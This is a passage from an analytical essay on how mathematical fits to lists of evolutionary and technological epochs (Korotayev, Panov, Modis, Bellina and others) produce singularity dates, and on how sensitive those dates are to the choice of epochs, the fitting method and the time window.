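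The total number of epochs, n, grows much more slowly than the rate. The epoch rate is the speed at which n increases, or dn/dt, so integrating it over time gives the count:

n = A − C ln(t* − t)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and A is a constant that depends on where the count starts. As t approaches t*, the logarithm falls without limit, so n grows to infinity, but very slowly. Each time the remaining time shrinks to a tenth, n rises by 2.3 times C. With C = 2.054, that is 4.7 epochs between 10,000 and 1,000 years before t*, and another 4.7 between 1,000 and 100 years before.

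The fitted curves imply more epochs than the lists contain. From the Milky Way, 10 billion years before 2029, to the internet, 34 years before that date, Korotayev's simplified formula implies 40 new epochs, but the Modis list has 26. From the origin of life to 1991, the formula for Panov's list implies 35 new epochs, but the list has 19. A curve with an R² of 0.999 therefore overstates the number of epochs by more than half. This happens because Korotayev assigned each rate to the start of its interval. The size of the resulting error follows from Panov's version of the calculation.

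### Panov's geometric progression

Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, estimated the date without using epoch rates. He assumed that the intervals form a geometric progression, in which dividing each interval by the same shortening factor α gives the next. He numbered the epochs from 0, the origin of life, so that the date of epoch n is

t_n = t* − T/αⁿ.

T is the time left at epoch 0, about four billion years. At epoch 1 the time left is T/α, at epoch 2 it is T/α², and so on. Taking logarithms gives

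log(t* − t_n) = log T − n log α.

If the assumption is right, plotting the logarithm of the time left against the epoch's number gives a straight line that falls by log α at each step. Panov chose the values of T, α and t* that brought his epochs closest to such a line. He got t* = 2004 ± 15 and α = 2.67 ± 0.15, which makes each interval a little over a third as long as the one before it.

Panov cites similar factors from the economist Graeme Snooks, who had suggested 3 for the history of life, and the physicist Sergei Kapitsa, who had suggested 2.5 to 3 for human evolution. Panov thought the exact dates mattered little for his analysis, and wrote that each could safely move by up to 30 per cent. That is reasonable for α, which depends on the whole list, but not for t*, because 30 per cent of the time since 1950 is already as large as the 15-year error he gives for the singularity date.

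Korotayev's and Panov's methods would give the same t* for a perfect geometric progression. For the real list, their results differ by 23 years. According to Korotayev, Panov's calculation ran to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991, so the two men used the same epochs. But Panov's method also uses each epoch's place in the sequence. If he had left out the rise of the reptiles, for example, every later point on his graph would have shifted by one place. In Korotayev's regression, the same omission would have merged two intervals into one and left the rest unchanged.

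This difference explains Panov's earlier date. If t* is 2027, the time left until t* at the five epochs from the beginning of the Middle Ages to 1991 is between 25 and 70 per cent longer than the best-fitting line gives for their epoch numbers. Moving t* earlier shortens the time left at all five, and shortens it by the largest proportion at the most recent. Repeating Panov's fit with Korotayev's dates gives about 2006, which is well within Panov's margin of error.

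Panov called his formula a description of the facts, not a theory of evolution, and warned against using it for serious predictions about the far future. He wrote the paper mainly to extend the line backwards. The first interval on his list, from the origin of life to the oxygen crisis, lasts 2.5 billion years. If the progression also covers the chemical evolution that preceded life, that stage should have lasted 2.67 times as long, or 6.7 billion years. Extending the fitted line directly gives 5.5 billion years. Both figures exceed the age of the Earth, and Panov cites evidence that the chemical stage on Earth took less than 0.2 billion years.

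He proposed that the chemistry had begun on older planets and that its products had reached the Earth through space. A simpler explanation is that the progression does not continue back before the first epoch on the list. Extending it backwards is as much an extrapolation as extending it forwards to t*, but the backward extrapolation can be tested against at least some evidence.

### How the numerator depends on the shortening factor

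Panov's formula shows where Korotayev's numerators of about 2 come from. Let x be the time left at some epoch. At the next epoch the time left is x/α, so the interval between them is

x − x/α = x(α − 1)/α.

The epoch rate is one divided by the interval, or

[α/(α − 1)]/x.

This is a hyperbola. If we assign each rate to the start of its interval, the numerator, C, is α/(α − 1), where α is the shortening factor. C is therefore 2 when α is 2, and 1.60 for Panov's α of 2.67.

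Assigning the rate to the start of each interval makes the curve too high everywhere. One divided by the interval is the average rate over the whole interval. Since epochs are supposed to be speeding up during that time, the true rate at the start is below the average.

The middle of the interval is a better choice. The time left there is halfway between x and x/α, which is x(α + 1)/(2α). Multiplying this by the epoch rate gives

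C = (α + 1)/(2(α − 1)).

Tsirel derived the same expression, which gives 1.10 for α = 2.67. Korotayev mentions in a note that his colleague Alexey Fomin also found that C is closer to 1 than to 2 when the rates are assigned to the midpoints.

The count of epochs needs yet another value. Solving Panov's formula for n gives

n = ln T/ln α − ln(t* − t)/ln α.

This has the same form as A − C ln(t* − t), with C = 1/ln α, so the count rises by exactly one whenever the time left before t* shrinks by a factor of α. Korotayev derives this formula for C in his appendix, where α = 2.67 gives a C of about 1.02, although his regression on the same list had given 1.886.

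| Shortening factor α | C with rates at the start | C with rates at the midpoint | C that gives the right count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 (the square root of e) | 2.54 | 2.04 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.44 |
| 2.67 (Panov's estimate) | 1.60 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| 2.72 (e) | 1.58 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

The midpoint value of C is always close to the correct one, but it is close to 1 only if α is close to e, about 2.718. The Modis list has more epochs and a smaller shortening factor. With t* at 2029, the time left shrinks by an average factor of 2.12 from one epoch to the next, so the midpoint value is about 1.4. The correct value, which gives a count of 26 epochs, is 1.33.

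Panov found it "funny" that his α was so close to e. If α were exactly e, C would be 1 and the equations would be very simple. Both he and Korotayev leave open whether the closeness to e has any deeper meaning. Panov's margin of error runs from 2.52 to 2.82, so his data are also consistent with an α of 2.6 or 2.8.

In a perfect progression, the placement of the rates changes only the numerator C, not t* or the exponent. Changing α also affects only C. Tsirel points out that doubling or halving the number of epochs would leave the curve's shape almost unchanged and affect mainly the numerator. C therefore mostly reflects how finely the compiler divided history. The "2" that Korotayev found on both lists also depends on where he placed the rates, so it is not a constant of evolution.

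### A date from three epochs

If the intervals form a geometric progression, three epochs are enough to calculate t*. Let their dates be t₁, t₂ and t₃, and let the two intervals between them be d₁ = t₂ − t₁ and d₂ = t₃ − t₂. The shortening factor is d₁/d₂. The intervals still to come are then d₂/α, d₂/α², d₂/α³ and so on, and their sum is

d₂/(α − 1).

Replacing α with d₁/d₂ turns this into d₂²/(d₁ − d₂). Adding it to the date of the third epoch gives

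t* = t₃ + d₂²/(d₁ − d₂).

The formula works only if the second interval is shorter than the first. If the intervals are equal, the denominator is zero and there is no date.

The last three epochs on Panov's list are dated 1835, 1950 and 1991, so the intervals between them are 115 and 41 years. Dividing the square of the second interval (1,681) by the difference between the two (74) gives 22.7 years, which puts t* that long after 1991, in late 2013. The shortening factor is 115/41, or 2.8, which is close to Panov's average, so the date falls between those that he and Korotayev got from the whole list.

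Modis's last three epochs are 1900, 1950 and 1995, with intervals of 50 and 45 years. The three-epoch formula divides the square of the second interval, 2,025, by the difference between the two, which is only 5, so t* is 405 years after 1995, in 2400. Korotayev's regression gives 2029 because it also uses the 24 earlier intervals, most of which shorten much more quickly. Preferring 2029 to 2400 means assuming that the recent slowdown is noise, and two intervals are too few to show whether it is.

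### The straight-line fit by Bellina and colleagues

Bellina and colleagues, whose theory of combinations leads to the same hyperbola, fitted it differently, using the intervals. If y = C/(t* − t), then the interval, 1/y, equals (t* − t)/C, which is a straight line that falls to zero at t*. Its slope, s, is 1/C, the number of years by which the interval shortens each year.

They did not let the line settle wherever it fitted best. Instead, they pinned it to the last known interval, which begins around the time of the transistor on both lists, and fitted only the slope. If that interval begins in year t₀ and lasts d₀ years, the line reaches zero at

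t* = t₀ + d₀/s.

For the Modis list, they used an interval of 45 years and found a slope of 0.513 ± 0.007. Dividing 45 by 0.513 gives 87.7 years, and their date is 2058 ± 18. For the Panov list, they rounded 1991 to 1990, which gave an interval of 40 years, and found a slope of 0.608 ± 0.002. Dividing 40 by 0.608 gives 65.8 years, and counting from 1950 gives a date of 2016 ± 3.

The date for the Modis list includes the 20-year dating slip described earlier. With t₀ at 1950 instead of 1970, their own formula gives

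1950 + 45/0.513 = 2037.7,

or about 2038. For the Panov list, which has no such slip, using 41 years instead of 40 for the last interval would move the date from 2016 to 2017.

Bellina and colleagues suggest that their dates differ from earlier ones because they used updated data and different fitting techniques. For the Modis list, the slip is the only change in the data, and it accounts for 20 of the 29 years between Korotayev's 2029 and 2058. The other nine come mainly from pinning the line. Korotayev's curve gives 38 years for the interval that begins in 1950, but the pinned line has to pass through the actual value of 45 years, so it reaches zero later.

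For the Panov list, the last interval is almost the same in both fits, so the difference in dates comes from the slope. A slope of 0.608 corresponds to C = 1.64, compared with Korotayev's 1.886. With an exponent of exactly 1, his regression would give 1.67, which is close to 1.64. His exponent is 0.01 higher than 1, and this therefore explains most of the 11-year gap between 2016 and 2027.

Pinning makes the date very sensitive to the length of the last interval. On the Modis list, each extra year in that interval moves t* by almost two years. Uncertainty in the slope alone would move the date by only about one year, so most of the published margin of 18 years presumably allows for error in the last interval, though the published estimate gives no separate figure for it.

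They also used the Modis list to forecast individual epochs, replacing the smooth curve with steps, each as long as the current interval. They date the last epoch to 2015 and forecast the next two for 2045 and about 2065. Since 2065 is later than their t* of 2058, they conclude that the idea of a singularity does not apply to the stepwise model, although they call the second forecast purely speculative. Modis counted from 2000, which would move the forecasts to 2025 and 2045. The second is still later than the corrected t* of 2038.

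But these steps lead to a singularity too. Over one interval, the rule dy/dt = sy² increases the epoch rate by a factor of 1 + s, so each interval is the previous one divided by 1.513. The intervals of 45, 30, 20, 13 years and so on form another geometric progression, which sums to 133 years. If continued without limit, the forecasts would converge on 2103 by their dating and 2083 by Modis's. The stepwise model postpones the singularity because it uses a smaller shortening factor than the list's average of about 2.1. It would avoid a singularity only if the steps had a fixed length.

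### Dates by list and method

The table gives the dates from each method. The three-epoch dates come from the formula above, and the rest are published results, except for the correction to the Modis date by Bellina and colleagues.

| List | Method | Main fitted values | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panov | Time left against epoch number (Panov) | α = 2.67 ± 0.15 | 2004 ± 15 |
| Panov | Last three epochs only | α = 2.8 | 2013 |
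| Panov | Straight line pinned to the last interval (Bellina and colleagues) | s = 0.608, so C = 1.64 | 2016 ± 3 |
| Panov | Log rate against log time left (Korotayev) | C = 1.886, exponent 1.01 | 2027 |
| Modis | Log rate against log time left (Korotayev) | C = 2.054, exponent 1.003 | 2029 |
| Modis | Straight line pinned to the last interval (Bellina and colleagues) | s = 0.513, so C = 1.95 | 2058 ± 18 as published, about 2038 with Modis's dates |
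| Modis | Last three epochs only | α = 1.1 | 2400 |

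## How the choice of epochs moves the date

The estimated date can depend heavily on which epochs a compiler picks. Changing a single recent epoch on the Modis list can move its date by decades, and other compilers have arrived at years from 1981 to 2106. Two lists with few epochs in common can still give similar dates. Korotayev applied the same regression to the Modis and Panov lists, which draw on different books, and got 2029 and 2027.

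### What the agreement between two lists shows

The agreement shows that many differences between the lists hardly matter. The lists differ most between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, and epochs that old carry almost no direct information about t*. Flowering plants appeared 139 million years before the singularity whether it comes in 2027 or 2060. Old epochs affect the date only indirectly, by helping to determine the slope and height of the line.

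The recent epochs affect the date much more, and the two lists nearly agree on them. Both have an epoch in 1950, and their last epochs are in 1991 and 1995, so their last intervals are 41 and 45 years. In a geometric progression, the time from the last epoch to the singularity is the last interval divided by α − 1. The average α is 2.1 for one list and 2.7 for the other. For any α between 2 and 3, a list that ends like these two gives a date between about 2011 and 2040.

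So the shared ending alone brings the dates within thirty years of each other, and chance could easily explain why they are even closer. Two dates picked at random from that range would fall within two years of each other about one time in eight. The closeness also depends on the method. The pinned line that Bellina and colleagues fitted gives dates 22 years apart for the same two lists, once the Modis dates are corrected.

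Korotayev was struck by the match, especially since a 1960 fit to world population had also given 2027. But he wrote in a footnote that he would not take such similar dates too seriously, because they involve "a very high degree of coincidence".

### Lists that give other dates

Grinchenko (2006), in *Meta-evolution of Nature System*, derived his epochs from a theory rather than from timelines. In this theory, nature is a hierarchy of systems that constantly adjust themselves, and an epoch is the formation of a new level. For human society, the levels begin with shared memory, speech, writing, the copying of information and computers. He expected neighbouring levels to differ in time scale by a factor of 10 to 20, as in engineered control systems, and chose 15.15 (e raised to the power e) from a 1982 study of biological development.

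Korotayev reports that Grinchenko's singularity date is 1981 and that Grinchenko regards the years since then as a slowdown. The date is early because the shortening factor, 15.15, is large. For example, if printing began in about 1450 and electronic computing in 1946, the interval between them is 496 years. Dividing that interval by one less than the factor, 14.15, gives 35 years from 1946 to the singularity. A factor of 10 would move the date to 2001, and a factor of 20 would move it to 1972. With a factor of 15.15, the level after computers would form in about 1979, which leaves no room in the list for the internet.

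Grinchenko's levels also contradict the idea of a single acceleration since the origin of life. By his reckoning, the levels of living nature formed at a steady pace, about one every 337 million years, and the earlier levels of the lifeless universe formed more and more slowly. Only the human levels in his scheme can therefore have a singularity date.

*The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* (Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, 2022) lists only technological changes from the last 40,000 years. It divides that time into four systems of production: hunting and gathering, crafts and farming, trade and industry, and science and cybernetics. Each system goes through the same six phases, from its first appearance in a few places, through its spread and dominance, to the preparation of the next system. The start of each phase counts as an epoch, which makes 20 epochs by 1995.

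Fitting this list with Korotayev's regression gave a singularity date of 2018, which is close to 2027 and 2029, but the list also ends with an interval of about 40 years that starts in the 1950s. Grinin and colleagues find the similarity between the curves "hardly surprising". They point out that seven of Panov's last eight epochs before 1991 involve major technological breakthroughs, so the lists overlap.

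They then added epochs that had not happened yet. Each of the six phases takes up a similar share of the lifetime of every system. The first phase, for example, took 33, 29 and 32 per cent of the three completed systems. They used such proportions to forecast that new phases would start in 2030, 2055, 2070 and 2080. With these included, the same regression gave a date of 2106. R² was 0.98 both times, so the quality of the fit does not favour either date.

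The authors' main result, 2106, follows largely from the forecasts. A fitted t* has to be later than the last epoch, so including an epoch in 2080 rules out every date before 2080. The forecasts depend on one observed length, the 40 years from 1955 to 1995 that the authors assign to the first phase of the current system. If that phase had ended in 1985, with the spread of personal computers, the whole system would end in about 2056 under the same proportions, instead of 2090. The proportions are also less exact than they look, because the authors rounded the older dates for the calculation.

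In Technology Networks' *Have Technological Advances Peaked?*, Korotayev said that a singularity had already occurred in 2018 and that we now live in "a decelerating world". He expected another wave of acceleration from about 2030, leading to a second singularity in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years. The two dates are 88 years apart, though they come from the same method and the same theory of technology.

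The physicist Laurent Nottale, the anthropologist Jean Chaline and the economist Pierre Grou listed the main economic crises of Western civilisation instead of breakthroughs, taking each crisis from the economy that dominated at the time. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) reprints their 14 dates. These run from the Neolithic in 6500 BC through Egypt, Greece, Rome, Byzantium, the Arab expansion and southern Europe to the Netherlands in 1650. Four British crises follow between 1775 and 1935, and an American one in 1975.

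Nottale and his co-authors fitted a "log-periodic" law, which is the same as Panov's geometric progression. Under this law, crises are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of the time left until the singularity. The calculated dates are the years in which a crisis is most likely, and real crises scatter around them. In the best fit, each interval between crises was shorter than the one before by a factor of 1.32, and the singularity date was 2080 ± 30.

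These values match the printed dates only if three of the 13 intervals count as two steps each. In 6500 BC, 8,580 years remained until 2080. Dividing that by 1.32 thirteen times leaves 232 years, which would put the last crisis in 1848. Dividing it sixteen times puts the crisis in 1979, close to the listed 1975. The fit therefore seems to include three crises that are not on the list, in about 4650 BC, 1780 BC and AD 1530. If every interval counts as one step, the best-fitting date moves from 2080 to the early 2040s.

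In *Scale relativity and fractal space-time* (2008), Nottale reports that the original 1996 study predicted the next crisis for 1997–2000, and that the market crashes of 1998 and 2000 supported this prediction. The following crises were due in 2015–2020 and 2030–2035. This schedule leaves out the 2008 financial crisis, which any list of major economic crises would now include.

A good log-periodic fit is also easy to find. In *La chronologie du jazz suit-elle une loi log-périodique ?* ("Does the chronology of jazz follow a log-periodic law?"), Brissaud (2007) fitted the same law to the succession of jazz styles. The fit gave a factor of 1.34, almost the same as for the economic crises, and a critical date of 1952 ± 4. That date was an average. The styles that came faster and faster gave about 1968, and the later styles, which came more and more slowly, gave about 1932. The intervals between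 styles were shortest in about 1954, so the accelerating styles alone would have put the turning point 14 years too late.

| List | What counts as an epoch | Method | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grinchenko | A new level in a theoretical hierarchy | Progression with a factor of 15.15 fixed by theory | 1981 |
| Grinin and colleagues, observed phases | The start of a phase in a system of production | Log rate against log time left | 2018 |
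| Nottale, Chaline and Grou | A main economic crisis in the West | Progression with a fitted factor of 1.32 | 2080 ± 30 |
| Grinin and colleagues, with forecast phases | The same, with forecasts up to 2080 | Log rate against log time left | 2106 |

### Adding, dropping and merging epochs

These lists differ in subject, length and method, so comparing them doesn't show how much any single choice affects the date. Changing one thing at a time in a single list would show this better.

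The Modis list ends in 1995. A compiler working today would probably add an artificial intelligence milestone, such as the release of ChatGPT in 2022. As an illustration, the epochs 1950, 1995 and 2022 are separated by intervals of 45 and 27 years. In the three-epoch formula, the square of the second interval (729) divided by the difference between the two (18) gives 40.5 years from 2022 to t*, which puts t* in about 2063.

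Another compiler might also include 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the boom in deep learning. The last three epochs are then 1995, 2012 and 2022, with intervals of 17 and 10 years. Dividing 100 by 7 gives 14.3 years, so t* is about 2036. The two compilers agree on everything up to 1995 and on the importance of ChatGPT, but their dates are 27 years apart.

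Even a one-year change in an epoch's date can matter. Modis's 2026 list dates artificial intelligence to 2023. Using 2023 instead of 2022 in the first example moves the estimated singularity from 2063 to 2069.

The three-epoch formula exaggerates such effects because it leaves out the rest of the list, so the next table also gives the date from Korotayev's regression on the whole altered list, to within a few years. Apart from the 2029 in the first row, these dates are illustrations, not published estimates.

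| Change to the Modis list | Last three epochs | Date from the last three epochs | Date from the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1900, 1950, 1995 | 2400 | 2029 |
| Leave out the Industrial Revolution (1775) | 1900, 1950, 1995 | 2400 | 2030 |
| Leave out modern physics, cars and aeroplanes (1900) | 1775, 1950, 1995 | 2011 | 2050 |
| Leave out DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy (1950) | 1775, 1900, 1995 | 2296 | 2085 |
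| Merge 1900 and 1950 into one epoch at 1925 | 1775, 1925, 1995 | 2056 | 2072 |
| Split the last epoch into the internet (1995) and the human genome (2000) | 1950, 1995, 2000 | 2001 | 2005 |
| Add ChatGPT (2022) | 1950, 1995, 2022 | 2063 | 2047 |
| Add deep learning (2012) and ChatGPT (2022) | 1995, 2012, 2022 | 2036 | 2033 |

Fitting the whole list reduces the spread, but the dates still range from 2005 to 2085. R² rounds to 0.999 in every row, so it gives no basis for choosing between the dates.

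An event's importance to historians has little to do with its effect on the date. Leaving out the Industrial Revolution barely changes the date. The merged interval from the Renaissance to 1900 is much longer than the line predicts, but it begins 568 years before 2029. Moving t* by ten years changes that distance by less than 2 per cent, so the error has little influence on t*. Leaving out 1950 makes the date more than fifty years later, because the last interval is then 95 years long and the regression can fit it only with a later t*.

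Several of these changes are as defensible as the original list. Panov's list, like the third row, has no epoch around 1900. The split between the internet and the genome uses the year scientists announced the genome's first draft, and Modis had no strong reason to treat two unrelated events as one. Yet the split would have put the singularity in about 2005, the year Kurzweil's book came out.

In a perfect progression, the number of epochs affects the shortening factor but not t*. Nottale's *Scale relativity and fractal space-time* reports a test of this on the fossil record. Stricter and looser thresholds of importance gave the same critical dates within the margins of error, which is good evidence that the dates for those fossil lineages do not depend on how finely the researchers divided the record.

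But t* stays the same only if the threshold adds or removes epochs evenly along the whole list. The changes in the table affect only the end of the list, where a compiler has the most candidates to choose from. On the Modis list, the date varies even when epochs are removed evenly. Keeping every second epoch, counting back from 1995, leaves 1461, 1900 and 1995 as the last three, and the formula gives 2021. The other half of the list ends with 560, 1775 and 1950, which gives 1979.

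### Rules that would limit the choice

A compiler who knows that the intervals are supposed to shrink can always find a reason to include one event and merge two others, even without intending to cheat. Setting the criteria before fitting the curve would prevent much of this. Grinchenko went furthest, since his theory fixes both the levels and the factor between them. Grinin and colleagues had also been developing their six-phase scheme for almost thirty years. However, they still had to choose a starting year for each phase, because a rule for what counts as a phase does not determine when it began. A stricter procedure would also fix the dates in advance and specify what to do when sources disagree.

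It would also help if several people independently compiled lists from the same instructions. Researchers could then fit a date to each list and report the spread. Modis collected thirteen timelines but merged them before fitting anything, and most of the compilers had been answering different questions. Kurzweil kept fifteen lists separate on his graph but calculated no dates from them. Korotayev has come closest in this group, by fitting two lists separately. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber compiled another list, with a date of 2040, but not from instructions shared with the other compilers.

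Readers also need to know what a compiler left out. Modis published his source timelines, so anyone can see which events never became epochs, though he did not give a reason for each omission. Korotayev recorded where Panov's Russian and English dates differ, so readers can easily check how much the choice of version matters. For example, the English list has the second industrial revolution in 1830 instead of 1835, which moves the three-epoch date earlier by less than two years.

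The easiest way to see which epochs the date depends on is to repeat the fit with each epoch left out in turn, which needs no new data. Johansen and Sornette did something similar with world population. They fitted a log-periodic curve to figures from year 0 to 1998, then removed one, two or three points from the beginning or the end, and in one case added a point for 1999. Seven of the eight fits agreed on a date of 2052 ± 10. They reported that the eighth, which used only data up to 1970, gave a clearly different result.

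Modis reported that dropping his first two epochs hardly changed his curves, but those are the epochs least likely to affect the date. Korotayev published no refits with epochs left out and no margin of error for 2027 or 2029. The three refits in the table above that each leave out one epoch give dates spanning 55 years.

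## Whether the date holds across time windows

If one law governs the whole acceleration, it should give roughly the same singularity date for any long stretch of history, called a window. Starting the window later, which drops the oldest epochs, changes the date fairly little, but ending it earlier, which drops the newest, can change the date by centuries.

### One curve over four spans

The strongest case for a stable date comes from four graphs that Korotayev drew from his equation for the Modis list. They cover the last 10 billion years, the period from 2 billion to 2.2 million years ago, the last 400,000 years and the last 12,000 years. The curve stays close to the data on all four. The graph of the last 12,000 years has ordinary axes, so large errors would be easy to see.

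The curve has only three adjustable numbers, so it could easily have matched the oldest intervals but missed the most recent ones. Yet its typical error is about a fifth of the interval in every part of the list: the 12 oldest intervals, the seven that begin between *Homo sapiens* and farming, and the seven since the invention of writing. An exponential curve fits the same list far worse, with an R² of only 0.28 compared with 0.999 for the hyperbola, according to Korotayev's (2017) lecture slides, *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*.

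However, Korotayev fitted the curve once, to the whole list, and then magnified parts of it. The graphs show that a curve ending in 2029 fits each span, but not that fitting each span separately would also give 2029, or that a curve ending a century later would look any worse.

### Moving the start of the window

The table shows what happens to the time left at each epoch on the Modis list if t* moves from 2029 to 2129.

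| Epoch | Years left until 2029 | Years left until 2129 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 4 billion | 0.0000025% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 2.2 million | 0.005% |
| Agriculture | 11,029 | 11,129 | 0.9% |
| Wheel, writing, early empires | 4,936 | 5,036 | 2% |
| Renaissance, printing | 568 | 668 | 18% |
| Industrial Revolution | 254 | 354 | 39% |
| Modern physics, cars, aeroplanes | 129 | 229 | 78% |
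| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 79 | 179 | 127% |

The curve typically misses an interval by a fifth, so a change of 1 per cent is far too small to notice. The epochs up to the invention of writing fit 2129 about as well as 2029. Almost all the evidence for one date over the other comes from the four intervals since the Renaissance.

Dropping the old epochs should therefore have little effect on the date, and this is true if the exponent stays at exactly 1. On the Modis list, the best date is about 2027 both for the whole list and for the epochs since the beginning of farming. On the Panov list, it moves from about 2019 to about 2031. (These refits, like the others in this section that carry no author's name, are illustrations based on the dates Korotayev used.)

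If the exponent is free to vary, as in Korotayev's regression, the short window is less reliable. A fit starting from farming gives about 2037 for the Modis list, with an exponent of 1.03, and about 1999 for the Panov list, with an exponent of 0.89. Seven or eight intervals are too few to determine both the exponent and the date. Including the older epochs helps by keeping the exponent close to 1, but the older epochs in almost any list of this kind would do that.

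World population data show the same trade-off, with later singularity dates going with larger exponents. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out that Johansen and Sornette tried dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and found exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. Yakovenko considers log-log plots suitable for finding the exponent but poor for finding the date.

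Panov's method is more sensitive to the starting point, because it numbers the epochs and assumes one shortening factor for all of them. In Korotayev's slides, Panov's formula gives 2004 when the list starts with the origin of life and 2064 when it starts with the Middle Palaeolithic, the age of the Neanderthals. This is one of the few published tests of an epoch list over different time windows. Fitting the formula to the last ten epochs on Panov's list moves the date less, from about 2006 to about 2026.

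The date moves later in both comparisons because the human epochs shorten more slowly than the biological ones. On Panov's list, the time left until the singularity shrinks by an average factor of about 2.8 per epoch before 125,000 years ago and about 2.4 after that. A smaller factor makes the remaining intervals add up to a longer time. A single straight line through all 20 epochs averages the two rates, so the timing of biological epochs, such as the rise of reptiles and mammals, affects the estimated date of the technological singularity.

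### Why R² says little about the year

Changing t* on the Modis list from 2029 to 2129 and refitting the equation's other two parameters lowers R² only from 0.9989 to 0.998. Both dates fit the list very well, but the squared error is about two thirds larger with 2129, so the data favour 2029.

R² barely changes because the intervals range from 6 billion years to 45 years, which makes even a large error look small. It can still be used to reject a curve of the wrong shape, such as the exponential, whose R² is 0.28, but not to choose between dates a century apart. To compare those dates, a researcher should report how much the squared error grows as t* moves away from its best value.

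### Moving the end of the window

Ending the list earlier is a better test of the date, because it removes the epochs that carry most of the information about t*. It also resembles a real forecast, since a researcher in 1900 could not have included the transistor.

The table gives two estimates for each ending. One uses the three-epoch formula, which extends the last two intervals as a geometric progression. The other repeats Korotayev's regression on every epoch up to that point. Most of the regression dates are rounded to about the nearest decade.

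| List | Last epoch included | Date from the last three epochs | Date from all epochs so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panov | 515 (beginning of the Middle Ages) | 1320 | about 1280 |
| Panov | 1500 (beginning of the modern period) | about 6890 | about 2050 |
| Panov | 1835 (steam and electricity) | late 2007 | about 2125 |
| Panov | 1950 (information revolution) | early 2010 | about 2060 |
| Panov | 1991 (global information networks) | late 2013 | 2027 |
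| Modis | 560 (fall of Rome, zero and decimals) | 1235 | about 1610 |
| Modis | 1461 (Renaissance, printing) | about 9900 | about 2200 |
| Modis | 1775 (Industrial Revolution) | 1943 | about 2130 |
| Modis | 1900 (modern physics, cars) | late 1982 | about 2040 |
| Modis | 1950 (DNA, transistor) | early 1983 | about 2006 |
| Modis | 1995 (internet, human genome) | 2400 | 2029 |

The Panov list gives the most impressive result, with successive estimates of 2007, 2010 and 2013. Its intervals from the Middle Ages onward are 985, 335, 115 and 41 years, each 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as the next. Someone who applied the formula in 1835 and updated the estimate twice over the next 156 years would have moved the date by only six years.

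Some of this agreement is luck, because 1500 is only the midpoint of Panov's range for the beginning of the modern period. Using 1450 instead changes the estimate from the window ending in 1835 to 2104, and using 1550 changes it to 1943. The estimate from the window ending in 1950 varies less, but still ranges from 1999 to 2027.

The run also starts with a poor estimate. If the list ends in 1500, the last two intervals are 1,165 and 985 years, which are so similar that the formula implies very slow acceleration and a singularity almost 5,400 years later. The Modis list has the same problem, since the intervals before its Renaissance epoch are 997 and 901 years. Both lists include the fall of Rome and the Renaissance but no epoch between them. Adding one for Song dynasty China, which had printing, gunpowder and paper money by about 1100, would give a very different result.

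For the Modis list, the time windows ending in 1900 and 1950 give singularity dates of 1982 and 1983. Neither date fits the list, because infinitely many epochs should have occurred by then, yet the next one listed is in 1995. Adding that epoch moves the estimate to 2400. Close agreement between successive estimates is therefore weak evidence that the date is right.

Fitting the whole list is much more stable. It avoids dates like 6890 and 9900 because the older intervals show that the acceleration had been faster. The results also give some support to the hyperbola. If 2029 is correct, a researcher using the Modis list up to 1775 would have predicted the singularity in 355 years instead of 254. With the list up to 1461, the forecast would have been about 740 years instead of 568. These errors of 30 to 40 per cent are reasonable for such a simple method.

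The dates the two lists would have given from 1461 onward range from 2006 to 2200, and they don't converge steadily. In 1950, the Modis list would have given 2006 and the Panov list about 2060. The last epoch on each list then moved the Modis date 23 years later and the Panov date about 33 years earlier, and only then were Korotayev's results two years apart. Bellina and colleagues similarly concluded from their own fits that the date "strongly depends on the chosen endpoint of the dataset".

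### The problem of hindsight

Even these shortened lists are better than any that a researcher of the time could have made. In 1835, nobody could date the Cambrian explosion, because radiometric dating was still decades away. People also didn't know which recent events would matter most. Panov chose the 1830s because he knew what steam and the telegraph led to, and he could ignore everything from that decade that had little lasting effect. The table therefore tests whether a modern list is internally consistent, which is easier than forecasting.

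In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose own list gives 2040, imagines a similar forecast made in 1525. A historian then might have listed Western printing in about 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, history would converge in about 1540. A modern compiler covers the same period with a single epoch, and the three-epoch formula then gives a date between 6890 and 9900. The historian's data were accurate, and the forecasts differ because the historian divided the period more finely than the modern compiler does.

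### Charlemagne, Elizabeth I and Napoleon

Testing a singularity date from earlier points in history goes back to a 1960 study in which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population. They used 24 estimates covering the time of Christ to 1958 and got a date of 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. They then calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted that date from the population figures of their own time.

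The table compares each margin with the time that was left. The years for the three rulers are approximate.

| Forecaster | Year | Years left until 2027 | Margin of error (years) | Margin as a share of the time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlemagne | 800 | 1,227 | 300 | 24% |
| Elizabeth I | 1600 | 427 | 110 | 26% |
| Napoleon | 1810 | 217 | 30 | 14% |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 1960 | 67 | 10 | 15% |

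Bellina and colleagues retell this test differently, saying that Charlemagne would have expected the singularity 300 years after his own time and Napoleon 30 years after his, or in about 1100 and 1840. But the original figures are margins of error around 2027, so the forecast improves as the date approaches. Bellina and colleagues use them as evidence that the date depends on the last observation, which is true of epoch lists but was not the result of the 1960 calculation.

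That calculation, however, assumed that the rulers had the right equation and tested only how precisely they could have used it. Charlemagne had no estimates of world population and no reason to expect hyperbolic growth. If he had used the epoch lists instead, his most recent epoch would have been the one around the fall of Rome, and Korotayev's regression would have given him a date of about 1280 or 1610. These dates are roughly 420 to 750 years too early if the singularity comes in the late 2020s.

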